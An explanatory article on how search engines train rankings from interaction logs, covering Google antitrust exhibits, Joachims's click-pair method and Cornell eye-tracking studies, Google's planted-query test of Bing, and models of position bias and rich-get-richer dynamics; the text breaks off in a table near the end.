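# How search engines learn from clicks, dwell time and returning users

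## What a search engine records and how the record trains it

A web search engine takes a few typed words, finds pages that might match them, and puts those pages in order. Early engines based this order, or ranking, mostly on the words in the pages and the links between them. Large engines now also train their ranking systems on an interaction log, which records queries, results shown, positions, clicks, timings and later actions. Researchers call this kind of evidence implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that the engine treats as a judgment of a result, although nobody asked the person for one.

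Google's *Logging & Ranking* (2023), an internal presentation from May 2020, calls learning from logs "the main mechanism behind ranking". The speaker admitted to trying to win over the colleagues who ran the logs, so the claim may be somewhat overstated. The slides are public only because of *United States v. Google*, the antitrust case that the Justice Department and a group of states brought in 2020. The department posted many of the trial exhibits in 2023, often years after Google's staff wrote them.

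### One search, and what the engine keeps of it

Suppose a woman finds a spider above her bath and types "are cellar spiders dangerous" into her phone. (They aren't dangerous to people.) The engine shows ten results. The second is a page titled "The most venomous spider in your home", and the fourth is a museum's page about the species. She clicks the second result, comes back after 40 seconds, scrolls, clicks the museum's page and does nothing more. The engine closes the session after a period of inactivity.

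| What the engine records | In this search |
|---|---|
| Query, language, time, place, device | "are cellar spiders dangerous", English, 21:14:02, her town, phone |
| Its own reading of the query | No spelling correction; main terms "cellar spiders" and "dangerous" |
| What it showed, in order | Ten links and a row of pictures |
| First click | Position 2, at 21:14:09 |
| Next action | Back on the results page at 21:14:49 |
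| Movement on the results page | A scroll past position 3 |
| Second click | Position 4, at 21:14:58 |
| After that | Nothing |

The fields are realistic. In its remedies decision in the Google case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described a "super query log" with much the same contents. The court also included in the data whether people click back from a page and how quickly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States, et al. v. Google LLC* (2022), a set of tutorial slides for the court, adds "attention" and earlier searches in the same session.

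Dwell time is the time between clicking a result and the next recorded action, so the first page has a dwell time of 40 seconds. The museum's page has none because no recorded action followed the click. She may have read the page to the end or put her phone down without reading it.

The table doesn't show whether cellar spiders are dangerous. The engine has no record of whether either page was true, whether she found her answer, or whether she believed what she found. She may have gone back after 40 seconds because she realised the page was wrong, because she had her answer but was still curious, or because the page frightened her and she wanted a second opinion. An engine whose owner also makes a browser may have a little more data. The notes published as the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) mention a popularity signal that uses data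 from Chrome. But that data is also a record of behaviour, and it doesn't show whether a page was true or whether she believed it.

### The pages and the reactions to them

An engine therefore works from two bodies of data, the search index and the interaction log. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025), quoting the court, defines the index as a database of public web pages that the engine can return for a query. Links between pages belong with the index even though people made them; Kim told his interviewers that Google's search engineers do not count links as user data. A Google slide reproduced in Search Engine Land's *7 must-see Google Search ranking documents in antitrust trial exhibits* treats a document's text, links from the web and user interactions as three separate sources of information about the document.

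In December 2016, Eric Lehman, who worked on ranking at Google, told colleagues that the company had little ability to understand documents directly. Instead, he said, "We look at people" (Lehman, 2023, *Ranking*). If a document got a positive reaction, Google took it to be good. Lehman called this a gross simplification, and it is less accurate now because language models have become far better at reading text. According to a passage of the remedies decision quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, Google has also used data about its users to crawl more websites and expand its index, so past searches partly determine which pages a search can return.

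### How a log entry becomes a training example

The spider search can't be used for training until somebody decides what the behaviour meant. Google's logging presentation describes the usual method. Engineers start with a small set of results that people have already judged good or bad, look at how searchers behaved with those results, and use the pattern to interpret the rest of the log. The speaker warned that people are erratic, so the method yields only statistical correlations. In his example, if someone clicks three results, all three are probably bad, because the query was hard.

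If the judged results show that people who come back within a minute have usually met a poor page, the engine can turn the evening's search into a pair, recording that the museum's page is better than the venomous-spider page for this query. A pair is useful because it is a weaker claim than a grade. Joachims (2007) found that clicks were difficult to interpret as absolute judgments but reasonably accurate, on average, as relative preferences.

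The pair goes to a preference model, which learns to predict which of several results people will choose or approve. In a common textbook form, the model computes a score *s* for each result from its features, such as the words in its title, the links to it and the reactions of earlier searchers. It then turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(museum page wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_museum − s_venomous))

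If the scores are 1.2 and 1.5, the model gives the museum's page a 43% chance. That page beat the other in the log, so training adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise its score relative to the other's. Each entry has little effect, but the effects add up over billions of entries. Because the weights attach to features, what the model learns also applies to pages and queries that the woman never saw. Google's systems differ in detail. Kim described most ranking signals as regressions (fitted curves) on page content, clicks and the grades of human raters. One of the cruder methods is the "Priors algorithm", which appears on a 2015 slide in Google's *Research* (2023). It scores each of several doors by how many people have gone through it.

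Engineers then need to test the model. *Unified Click Prediction*, a presentation written in January 2016 (Lehman, 2023), describes the test as "train on the past, predict the future". A model passes if it forecasts new clicks better than the baseline does. Lehman liked this test because it gives a number, whereas search quality as a whole does not. The test doesn't penalize a model for learning that the words "most venomous" attract people. Lehman wrote that an engine that simply showed what people want to click would promote click-bait and pornography and demote official pages. His strategy was to predict clicks, boost the results likely to get them, and then repair the damage.

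### What a rater's grade adds

Relevance labels, the grades that trained human raters give to results for a query, anchor this process. Raters must be paid for their time, while log entries are a by-product of ordinary searches, so there are far more log entries than labels. Lehman compared about a million ratings with roughly 100 billion clicks, or 100,000 clicks per rating, with a billion new examples of behaviour arriving every day.

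He gave a good example of how the extra volume helps. The click data indicated that pages with "dvm" in the title, for Doctor of Veterinary Medicine, ranked too low for queries beginning with "dr", a pattern that no affordable team of raters would have found. The click data contained about a million relevant cases, roughly as many as there were human ratings in total, and only a couple of those ratings were relevant.

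Clicks also provide fresher information than raters do. *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023) quotes a 2021 Google document about a system that uses the last 24 hours of logs, with a delay of about ten minutes. Oard was an expert witness against Google and argued that such data matter a great deal, but the documents he quoted are Google's own. One gives the example of the query "nice pictures" on the day of the attack in Nice, when people wanted news and photographs from the French city and the system could suppress the usual block of images. Other Google documents on his slides report that raters undervalue fresh results, may not understand technical queries and cannot judge popularity accurately.

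Raters, however, can judge a page that nobody has clicked. In 2008 a commenter on The Noisy Channel, the blog that published *How Google Measures Search Quality* (2008), pointed out that searchers rarely go past the first ten results, so clicks alone will hardly ever show that the page at position 12 should swap places with the one at position 2. From experience, the commenter considered 20 to 50 judged documents per query a reasonable training set. Lehman conceded in his 2016 talk that learning from searchers' reactions also fails when a document is new, recently changed or rarely shown.

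The main difference between a rater's grade and a click is what each one means. A rater is asked how well a result satisfies a query. *Google is magical*, another Google presentation, from October 2017, treats a click as an answer too, to the implicit question "Which of these ten results is best?" That seems too generous. The woman with the spider had read ten titles and snippets but none of the pages, so her first click showed only which title looked most worth opening. Raters' grades are limited too, because a rater has to guess what a stranger meant by a few words, and a result graded as relevant may still be false.

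### Two kinds of return

Search engines usually treat a quick return differently from a return visit. If a user comes back to the results page soon after a click, as the woman did after 40 seconds, that quick return usually counts against the clicked page. Kim described one of Google's basic signals as how long users had historically stayed on a linked page before bouncing back. A return visit is when the user comes back to the search service in a later session, perhaps the next day to look for a recipe, and it usually counts in favour of the service.

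Both readings are guesses about averages. A page that gives a telephone number in its first line will produce many quick returns from people who found what they wanted. Surge AI, which sells human data labelling and so has an interest in the matter, accepts that happy searchers keep searching but doubts that unhappy ones switch to a competitor. The antitrust case lends that doubt some support, because Google paid phone makers and browser developers to make it the default engine, and people who never change a default come back whatever they think of the results. If the woman searches "cellar spider bite" the next evening because the first answer left her worried, her return still counts as a sign of satisfaction.

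### The feedback loop

The log would be easier to interpret if the engine merely watched. But it chose what the woman saw, and her reaction will help to choose what the next person sees:

1. The engine ranks the pages and shows the top of the list.
2. People look, click, come back or leave, choosing only among what they see.
3. The engine logs what they did.
4. It trains on the log and produces the next ranking, which goes back to step 1.

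Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, describe the same cycle in systems that recommend films or products. Their central point, which also holds for search, is that data on user behavior are observational rather than experimental, because the system chooses what people can react to.

Suppose two equally useful pages rank first and second, 90% of people look at the first and 50% at the second, and 30% of those who look at a page click it. After a thousand searches, the first page has 270 clicks and the second has 150. An engine that counts raw clicks keeps the order, and after another thousand searches the totals are 540 and 300. The first page's lead has doubled from 120 clicks to 240, although it is no better than the second. The extra clicks a page gets from being looked at more are called position bias. Trust bias adds clicks from people who assume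 that the engine ranks well. In notes of another interview published by the U.S. Department of Justice, the example is the query "currency conversion", where a reasonable link in first place may be no better than the one below it. A signal that ignored position would have reinforced the existing order, and a Google engineer had developed a version to avoid this.

More data will not fix the problem. Training minimises a model's average error over the results that people saw and reacted to, while the goal is a low average error over all the results they might have seen. Chen and colleagues explain that when these two sets of results are distributed differently, the best model for one is generally not the best for the other, however large the sample.

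Searchers adapt as well. Search Engine Journal reports that Google's Elizabeth Tucker has observed people entering more complex queries as the engine's results improve. Smith and Kantor, in *User Adaptation*, started from studies that had found only a weak relation between how well a retrieval system performs and how well its users succeed. They hypothesized that people succeed by changing how they search. If so, a log can contain many successful searches even when the ranking is poor.

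The loop is not bad in itself, and the veterinary example suggests that it can build up real knowledge. Lehman described it as a kind of induction in which each searcher benefits from earlier searchers' reactions and adds new ones.

### What kind of thing did the system learn?

*Google is magical* makes a larger claim, that people's "actions teach us about the world". This may sometimes be true. If searchers who know about spiders leave the false page and settle on the museum's, a model trained on their behaviour will come to favour the true page without any knowledge of zoology. In the Nice example, the log instead reflected what searchers needed, which had changed within hours. And if thousands of people open "The most venomous spider in your home" because it alarms them, the model learns about their susceptibility, meaning their tendency to respond to features that make a result neither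 truer nor more useful.

A search engine that learns from its log may learn about the world, about searchers' needs, or about their susceptibility. Better click prediction cannot show which, because all three help to predict clicks. Longer dwell times and more return visits cannot show it either, since they come from the same log and a frightening page can hold attention very well.

Researchers need a measure from outside the log to tell whether clicks reflect the truth of a page, the needs of users or their susceptibility to alarming titles. To test for truth, they can take questions with known answers, have experts grade the pages, and check whether the pages that get more clicks are the correct ones. To test for needs, they can give people a task and see whether they complete it, or ask them afterwards what they were looking for. To test for susceptibility, they can change only a page's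 title, making it more alarming but no more informative, and count the clicks again. Any rise is then due to the title, and a model that ranks the page higher as a result has learned nothing more about the page's subject.

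## The Cornell eye-tracking experiments: what a click says about a result

Several early systems used clicks in the simplest way, counting each one as a vote for the page. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Thorsten Joachims argued that a click is better understood as a comparison between the page a person opened and the pages she passed over. He built a learning method on this idea, and then he and his colleagues at Cornell University tracked students' eye movements to find out whether people look at the results they seem to reject.

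### Turning clicks into comparisons

Joachims took his evidence against counting clicks as votes from LASER, a search engine for the web pages of Carnegie Mellon's computer science school. LASER had run with three ranking methods that, in people's subjective judgment, differed a lot in quality. Yet the average position of the results people clicked was almost the same for all three (6.26, 6.18 and 6.04). People had apparently scanned the top of whatever list they got and clicked the most promising results there, even when those results were poor.

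A click becomes more informative once we also consider what the person skipped. In Joachims's example, someone searches for "support vector machine", a technique in machine learning, and clicks results 1, 3 and 7. If she read down the list, she saw result 2 before she clicked result 3, and decided against it. So result 3 probably suits her better than result 2. The same argument applied to result 7 gives four more pairs:

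- Result 3 beats result 2.
- Result 7 beats results 2, 4, 5 and 6.

The click on result 1 produces no pair, because there was no result above it to skip. Results 8 to 10 aren't in any pair either, because she may never have seen them.

Every pair puts a lower result above a higher one, so a page can't gain from this rule just by sitting at the top and collecting clicks, as the first page did when it extended its lead in the earlier thousand-search example. But a model could satisfy all five pairs by reversing the list. Joachims therefore added 50 artificial pairs for each clicked page, which ranked that page above other candidates picked at random. These kept the new ranking fairly close to the original ones.

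### The Ranking SVM

Standard learning algorithms expected examples with labels such as "relevant" and "not relevant", and pairs don't have those. Joachims adapted the support vector machine (SVM), which normally learns to sort examples into two classes. His aim was to get as few pairs as possible in the wrong order. If a ranking of *m* pages has *Q* pairs in the wrong order, its agreement with the ideal ranking is

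τ = 1 − 2Q / [m(m − 1)/2]

Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree. Suppose the ideal order of five pages is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the engine shows 3, 2, 1, 4, 5. Of the ten pairs of pages, seven are in the right order and three are in the wrong order, so τ is (7 − 3)/10, or 0.4.

Finding the weights that make *Q* as small as possible is too hard to do exactly on a large problem. The Ranking SVM solves an easier one:

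minimise ½ w·w + C Σ ξᵢⱼₖ

subject to w·Φ(qₖ, dᵢ) ≥ w·Φ(qₖ, dⱼ) + 1 − ξᵢⱼₖ and ξᵢⱼₖ ≥ 0, for every pair in which page dᵢ beat page dⱼ on query qₖ.

- **Φ(qₖ, dᵢ)** is a list of features describing how page dᵢ matches query qₖ, such as how closely its title resembles the query.
- **w** is the list of weights that the method learns, one for each feature. The product w·Φ(qₖ, dᵢ) is the page's score.
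- **ξᵢⱼₖ**, the slack, measures how far a pair falls short of the requirement that the winner score at least 1 point more than the loser.
- **Σ** adds up the slack over all the pairs.
- **C** sets how much slack costs compared with large weights.

In the spider search, the museum's page scores 1.2 and the venomous-spider page scores 1.5. If the museum's page should rank higher, the slack is 1.3. Raising its score to 2.0 corrects the order but leaves a slack of 0.5, which reaches zero only when the score is 2.5. Any pair in the wrong order has a slack of at least 1, so the total slack is never less than the number of wrong pairs. The term ½ w·w keeps the weights small. Without it, a method with thousands of features and a few hundred queries could more or less memorise the log.

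### The trial in Dortmund

To test the method on live users, Joachims built Striver, a search engine that collected results from Google, MSNSearch, Excite, Altavista and Hotbot and reranked them. From 31 October 2001, about 20 researchers and students in an AI group at the University of Dortmund used it for their ordinary searches. By 20 November, they had entered 260 queries that led to at least one click. Joachims trained the Ranking SVM on these queries and clicks, then tested the learned ranking until 2 December.

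For the test, Striver merged two rankings into one list so that, at any point in the list, a reader had seen almost the same number of results from each. Readers couldn't tell which ranking a result came from. Neither ranking had an advantage in position, so more clicks on one ranking's results were evidence that readers preferred it.

| Opponent of the learned ranking | More clicks on the learned ranking | More clicks on the opponent | Tie or no clicks |
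|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 29 queries | 13 | 46 |
| MSNSearch | 18 | 4 | 18 |
| The five engines merged without learning | 21 | 9 | 22 |

All three differences were statistically significant at the 95% level. I'd put more weight on the win over the merged baseline, in the last row of the table, than on the win over Google. The learned ranking could use Google's own positions as features, and one of its largest weights went to pages in Google's top ten. The merged baseline also drew on all five engines, so beating it is better evidence that the clicks improved the ranking.

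The system mostly learned from the click log what one group of about 20 searchers needed. It gave a positive weight to pages from CiteSeer, an index of scientific papers, which makes sense for AI researchers but would be a nuisance to someone looking for a recipe.

### Where the students looked

The method assumes that people read from the top and see the results they skip. A log can't confirm this, because unseen and rejected results look the same in it. Joachims, Granka and colleagues used an eye tracker to tell them apart (*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, 2005). They counted a result as seen when the eyes rested on it, typically for 200 to 300 milliseconds.

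The researchers recruited 34 Cornell undergraduates for a first study and got usable eye recordings from 29. Each student answered the same ten questions, starting from Google and choosing their own queries. Five questions asked for a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan, the statistician. The other five asked for a fact, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. The researchers removed the advertisements and told the students only that the study was about how people search the web.

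Students looked at the first two results almost equally often, but their first click was on the first result far more often than on the second. Looks dropped off after the second result and again after the sixth or so, where most students had to scroll. Those who scrolled gave results 6 to 10 fairly similar attention.

The next table gives the percentage of clicks before which the student had looked at each result.

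| | Clicked result 1 | Clicked 2 | Clicked 3 | Clicked 4 | Clicked 5 | Clicked 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at 1 | 90.6 | 76.2 | 73.9 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 45.5 |
| Looked at 2 | 56.8 | 90.5 | 82.6 | 53.3 | 63.6 | 54.5 |
| Looked at 3 | 30.2 | 47.6 | 95.7 | 80.0 | 81.8 | 45.5 |
| Looked at 4 | 17.3 | 19.0 | 47.8 | 93.3 | 63.6 | 45.5 |
| Looked at 5 | 8.6 | 14.3 | 21.7 | 53.3 | 100.0 | 72.7 |
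| Looked at 6 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 8.7 | 33.3 | 18.2 | 81.8 |

(Some students seem to have clicked a result without looking at it. The researchers put this down to the limits of the tracker and to peripheral vision.)

The assumption behind the pairs is roughly right near the top of the list but less reliable further down. Students who clicked result 3 had already looked at result 2 in 83% of cases, but for clicks on result 6 the figure was only 55%. A pair like "result 7 beats result 2" is therefore less secure than "result 3 beats result 2". The figures for low positions may also rest on very little data, because every percentage in the last two columns is a multiple of one-eleventh, which suggests that each column describes only 11 clicks.

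### Swapped and reversed results

The first result got many more clicks than the second, even though students looked at both about equally often. Google may have put the better page first, or students may have clicked the first result because Google had put it there. Clicks on the normal ranking don't show which explanation is right, because better pages also tend to rank higher.

A second study changed the order of results for some students, to separate a result's position from Google's ranking of it. Of 22 new students, 16 gave usable eye recordings. Six of the 16 saw Google's normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page of ten reversed. None of the students suspected a change. Separate judges, who weren't trained raters, ordered the results by how promising their titles and snippets looked. The following counts are for pages of results, and "first" means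 the top result on the page as the student saw it.

| Order | Judges' preference | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Normal | No difference | 9 | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| Swapped | No difference | 11 | 3 | 0 | 36 |

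Students' clicks depended partly on the order of the results. With the normal order, students who clicked just one of the two results chose the better one 19 times out of 20 when it came first and 2 times out of 7 when it came second. With the swapped order, the figures were 15 out of 16 and 7 out of 17. The cases where the judges saw no difference are perhaps the clearest evidence, because quality can't explain the students' choices. In those cases, students chose the first result 20 times and the second 4 times.

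These findings support treating trust bias as separate from position bias. Position bias affects clicks through where people look, and the top two results got similar numbers of looks, so looking alone doesn't seem enough to produce the gap in clicks. The swap rules out the explanation that Google's first choice was simply better.

I don't think the separation is complete. In the first study, students who clicked the first result had looked at the second beforehand only 57% of the time. The rest of the time, they took the first acceptable result without comparing the two. They may have trusted Google, or they may have been in the habit of starting at the top and stopping when they could. The researchers became more careful in their later work. In 2005 they concluded that users had substantial trust in the engine. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*,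 Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) concluded only that position substantially influenced clicks, and offered trust as a conjecture.

Reversing the order of the results was a harsher test, because it moved the best ones to the bottom. Students looked further down the page, and the average position of their clicks went from 2.66 to 4.03. If they had clicked the same results as before, the average would have been about 8.3, so their clicks moved roughly a quarter as far as those results did. One possible reason they didn't move further is that some students never scrolled down to the best results.

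The reversed order also revealed what the researchers call quality-of-context bias, in which a result gets clicks because its neighbours are poor. With 1 as the best rank, the judges ranked the clicked results 2.10 on average in the normal order and 2.45 in the reversed order. Students lowered their standards when the list got worse, much as the users of LASER seem to have done.

In *In Google we trust* (2007), Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues interpreted an eye-tracking experiment with college students more boldly, as evidence of substantial trust in Google's ranking. The students examined degraded results more closely but still did worse, so effort recorded in a log is not necessarily a sign of success. A later eye-tracking study, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, points out that such trust is hard to correct because people can judge a search engine only by the results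 they see.

### How often the pairs were right

None of this matters much for training if the pairs are still accurate. Joachims and colleagues tested five ways of turning clicks into pairs by comparing the resulting pairs with the judges' preferences. Random guessing would agree with the judges half the time.

| Rule for making a pair | First study, titles and snippets | Second study, reversed order, titles and snippets | Second study, whole pages, all orders |
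|---|---|---|---|
| A clicked result beats skipped results above it | 80.8% | 83.0% | 78.2% |
| The last clicked result beats skipped results above it | 83.1% | 84.6% | 80.9% |
| A clicked result beats a skipped result directly above it | 82.3% | 79.5% | 80.7% |
| A clicked result beats an unclicked result directly below it | 84.1% | 70.0% | 67.4% |
| A later click beats an earlier click | 67.2% | 28.6% | 64.3% |
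| Two judges agree with each other | 89.5% | not given | 86.4% |

Joachims's original rule from 2002 holds up well. Its accuracy came within about nine percentage points of the agreement between judges, and reversing the order of the results did not change it significantly. We should expect this if the rule produces a pair only when a person passes over a higher result to click a lower one.

The rule that a clicked result is better than the one below it gets most of its accuracy from Google's order, which was already fairly good. It looks like the best rule in the first study, but its pairs always agree with the order on the page, so it would have been right 62.4% of the time even if someone had blindly clicked the first result every time. An engineer who tested it only on normal rankings would conclude that it worked very well, and then train a model to repeat the existing ranking.

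In the spider search, the woman clicked results 2 and 4, so the safer rule places the museum's page above results 1 and 3, which she skipped. It can't compare the museum's page with the venomous-spider page, because she clicked both. That comparison requires the rule that a later click beats an earlier one, which is the least reliable of the five. This rule agrees more often with judgments of whole pages than with judgments of titles and snippets (64.3% against 46.9% for the second study as a whole), though with so few cases the difference could be chance. The researchers suggest that a misleading snippet sometimes attracts the first click and the person then comes back for something better. The 40-second return would therefore be useful to an engine as well as the order of the clicks.

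A search engine can also learn when people click nothing and try another query. About 40% of queries in the second study got no click. If a student then changed her query and clicked a result, Joachims and colleagues inferred that this result was more relevant than the top result of her earlier query. Judges who read the pages agreed with these inferences 85.4% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. This method can identify relevant pages that the first query didn't return. For example, if someone searches for "oed", clicks nothing, and then finds what she wants under "oxford english dictionary", the engine can link the two queries. In the laboratory, the researchers knew which queries belonged to the same question, but a search engine has to infer this.

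These numbers have wide margins of error. The 28.6% in the table for the reversed order has an uncertainty of up to 27.5 points either way. The tests also treat each observation as independent, which Joachims and colleagues warn may not be true of several pairs from one query. The same concern applies to many pages of results from one student. The students, most of whom considered themselves skilled searchers, worked for course credit on questions someone else had chosen. The study can show that an effect exists in such a group, but it can't reliably show how large the effect is among the public, or whether a worried person looking up a spider bite behaves the same way.

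Other experiments make it less likely that the effect was limited to the Cornell students. *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* (2007), from Microsoft, found that people looking for information tried the top results even when these seemed less relevant. They did so less when looking for a particular site, where the right answer is easier to recognise. Friese, Kruff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond States*, cite position bias as an established finding. One of their datasets comes from a news-search experiment that showed results in random order, a more thorough version of the Cornell swap. Large engines can try to remove the effect of position statistically, as researchers have attempted with Baidu's logs.

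The judges assessed only relevance, so their judgments can't show whether clicks favour accurate pages. Based on the Cornell evidence, preferences between pairs of results inferred from clicks are a fair guide to what a person with a given question would want to open, as long as the rule for inferring them doesn't simply favour results that already rank higher.

### When the results are no longer a list

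The Cornell students saw ten results in a column. Search pages now often include rows of pictures or products, and streaming services arrange whole screens as carousels, rows that people can scroll sideways. In *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026) tested whether the old assumptions hold for these layouts, using eye recordings of 87 people choosing films on 2,375 screens. Each screen had ten rows of 15 films, with five films in each row visible at a time.

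Attention peaked at the top left and again at the top right, whereas on a page of search results it tends to just fade from the top left. After people scrolled a row sideways, they looked most at the right-hand side of the new set of films, near the arrow they had just clicked. They mostly ignored the headings. They looked at the first film in the top row on 91% of screens and at that row's heading on 26%.

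Before clicking a film, people had usually looked at nearly all the initially visible films in the rows above, and at the visible films in the clicked row, including those to the right of the one they clicked. Kang and colleagues call this an L-pattern. It suggests that "skipped above" might still be a sensible reading for the films that were visible from the start. But a rule copied from search lists would miss real rejections to the right of the click, and would wrongly count films hidden further along the rows above as rejected.

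The study also tested the examination hypothesis, which many statistical models of clicking rely on:

P(click) = P(look) × P(click, given a look)

The hypothesis is that position affects only whether a person looks at an item. Once they have looked, only the item's attractiveness should affect whether they click. Trust bias violates this hypothesis, because people favour the higher of two items they have seen. In the second column of films, people clicked after 3.9% of looks in the top row and 1.3% in the sixth row. The third column showed a smaller gap in the same direction, and the other three visible columns showed no significant difference. Kang and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis fails on this dataset, and they think the pattern closely resembles trust bias.

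I'm not fully convinced. The rows were shuffled only once, when the screens were made, and everyone saw the same 30 screens. So each position held only 30 films, however many people looked at them, and a few unusually tempting films in the top row could produce much of the gap. Shuffling the rows again for each person would separate the effect of the film from the effect of its position, because the same film would appear sometimes at the top and sometimes in the middle.

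## Rankings decided by clicks alone: Google's planted queries and an experimental search engine

The Cornell students clicked on pages that Google had already selected using other evidence, such as the words on them. Clicks are nearly always combined with such evidence, so it's hard to tell how they would affect a ranking by themselves. In December 2010, Google's engineers ran a test that removed almost all the other evidence, although their aim was to catch a competitor.

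### The planted queries

Google's suspicion of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, began with a misspelled query in mid-2010. When someone typed "torsoraphy", Google showed results for "tarsorrhaphy", an eye operation, with Wikipedia's page about it first. Bing didn't correct the spelling but still put the same page first. According to Search Engine Land's *Google*, a report from February 2011, Google's staff then noticed in October that Bing's top ten results overlapped with Google's much more than before. They suspected that Microsoft was using its browser, Internet Explorer, to collect what people did on Google.

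The test went as follows:

1. The engineers wrote temporary code that let them put a chosen page at the top of Google's results for a chosen query.
2. They made up about 100 queries that nobody would type, such as "hiybbprqag" and "mbzrxpgjys". Beforehand, both engines returned nothing for these, or a few poor matches.
3. For each query, they planted a real page that had nothing to do with it.
4. From 17 December, about 20 engineers entered the queries on laptops at home and clicked the top result. They used Internet Explorer with two features switched on, the Bing Toolbar and Suggested Sites. As Expert Reviews' *Google says Microsoft Bing copies its search results* explains, both could send data to Microsoft.

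By 31 December, Bing had shown some of the planted pages for the same nonsense queries. Seven to nine of the 100 worked, depending on when Google checked, and Google didn't know why the others had failed.

Google accused Microsoft of cheating and copying, which Microsoft denied (Mintz, 2011, *Google accuses Microsoft's Bing of 'cheating, copying' search results*). Stefan Weitz, a director of Bing, told Search Engine Land that the toolbar's data were "one of many input signals" and that the experiment looked like a hack to manipulate them. Harry Shum, who debated the matter with Google for Microsoft, said Bing used more than 1,000 signals and features and called the matches outliers, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Bing VP Denies Copying Google Search Results*. Matt Cutts of Google replied that Google had found overlap in popular queries too.

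Both companies could be right about the mechanism, because a signal that is a very small part of the formula can still decide the result when there is no other evidence. Suppose clicks supply at most 1 point of a page's 100-point score. For "are cellar spiders dangerous", thousands of pages score points for their words and links, so one more point rarely matters. For "hiybbprqag", every page scores zero on everything else, so a single point from clicks is enough to rank a page first.

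However, the engineers always clicked the planted page, and Search Engine Land describes no comparison in which they saw it without clicking. The test therefore can't rule out that Microsoft's software picked up the top result directly from Google's page. Clicks are the more likely explanation, because Microsoft admitted using records of people's browsing. If so, clicks could get a page unrelated to the query into Microsoft's results, at least some of the time.

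Twenty people clicked the planted pages because they had been told to, and the log didn't record that reason. None of them needed the pages or found them tempting, so their clicks did not teach Bing what draws people regardless of truth or need. In the "torsoraphy" case, the same kind of record may have taught Bing something useful, namely which page people want when they misspell the name of an operation. People could only click what Google showed them, so Bing would have learned this partly from Google's spelling correction, and one engine's ranking can in this way shape the log that trains another.

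Google employed the engineers, so the test also shows, on a small scale, what paid clicks can do. Some sellers of clicks pay people to search for a phrase, open a client's page and stay on it for a while, and others use software that imitates this. The trade is best documented for advertisements, where each fake click costs an advertiser money and advertising networks refund clicks they judge invalid. For ordinary search results, much of the evidence comes from sellers and from small tests by marketers, who can't see what else changed in the ranking. Google's staff considered clicks easy to manipulate, and a large engine can try to filter out suspicious ones. Rare queries are presumably the easiest to manipulate, because they get few honest clicks.

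### Two equally good pages

In the earlier thousand-search example, position bias widened the lead of a page that already ranked first. It can also give one of two equally good pages a lead when neither starts ahead. Suppose people click the first result in 60% of searches and the second in 30%, whichever page is in each position. The engine picks the initial order at random, then ranks the pages by their total clicks so far.

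If page A gets the first click and keeps its lead, after 1,000 searches it will have about 600 clicks and page B about 300. Someone who counts clicks as votes will conclude that A is twice as good. If the engine had shown each order in half of the searches, both pages would have had about 450 clicks.

B can catch up only by luck, and its chances shrink quickly. If a click on one page doesn't affect the chance of a click on the other, then in any search:

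- A gains a click on B with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.
- B gains a click on A with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

If B is *k* clicks behind, the chance that it ever catches up is (0.12/0.42)^*k*. That is 29% when B is one click behind and about 0.2% when it is five behind, so a handful of early searches can settle the order permanently.

This is a simple case of a rich-get-richer dynamic, in which an early advantage brings further advantages. *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* (Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic, 2019) proves a more general result for lists of any length. It assumes position bias and the examination hypothesis, so each page has a fixed chance of appealing to anyone who looks at it. A ranking by total clicks then eventually stops changing, with probability 1. It can settle on any order in which each page gets clicks more often than the page below it, and there may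 be several such orders.

Some of them have a worse page on top. Suppose everybody looks at the page ranked first and half of people look at the one ranked second, as in the example above, but B now appeals to 80% of those who look at it and A to 60%. With A on top, people click A in 60% of searches and B in 40%, so A can stay on top forever. Starting from a tie, A ends up permanently on top about 27% of the time. B is certain to overtake A only if it is at least twice as appealing.

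Correcting the clicks for position would help, but it may not remove the dynamic entirely. Analytis and colleagues point out that popularity can change how useful something is, or how useful people think it is. A social networking app, for example, is more useful because it has many users.

### Searchers with opinions

The two pages in the example differ only in how many people like them. For many questions, though, pages give different answers and searchers already have a view. *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (Germano and Sobbrio, 2018) models this situation, using the example of a parent who wants to know whether to vaccinate a child.

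In the model, a question has two possible answers, one of which is true, and each website always gives the same answer. Searchers arrive one at a time and click one site each. Each searcher has a hunch about the truth, which is right with probability *p*, and an impression of what most sites say, which is right with probability *μ*. Both probabilities are above one half. A searcher values a site for agreeing with her hunch (weight *γ*) and for giving what she thinks is the majority answer (weight 1 − *γ*).

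The chance that she clicks site *m* is

ρₘ = rₘ^α vₘ / Σⱼ rⱼ^α vⱼ

- **vₘ** is the value of the site's content to her. If several sites give the same answer, they share its value equally.
- **rₘ** is the site's ranking weight. The weights of all the sites add up to 1.
- **α** is attention bias, the strength with which ranking affects her choice. At α = 0, ranking has no effect.

After each search, the engine moves the weights a little towards the latest click probabilities:

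new rₘ = ν × old rₘ + (1 − ν) × ρₘ

Here ν is a number between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more slowly the ranking changes.

Whether an early lead grows depends on α. Take two sites that give the same answer, with ranking weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and ignore all the others. The next click is divided between them like this:

| Attention bias α | Chance of a click on each site | What happens to the lead |
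|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% and 45% | Shrinks |
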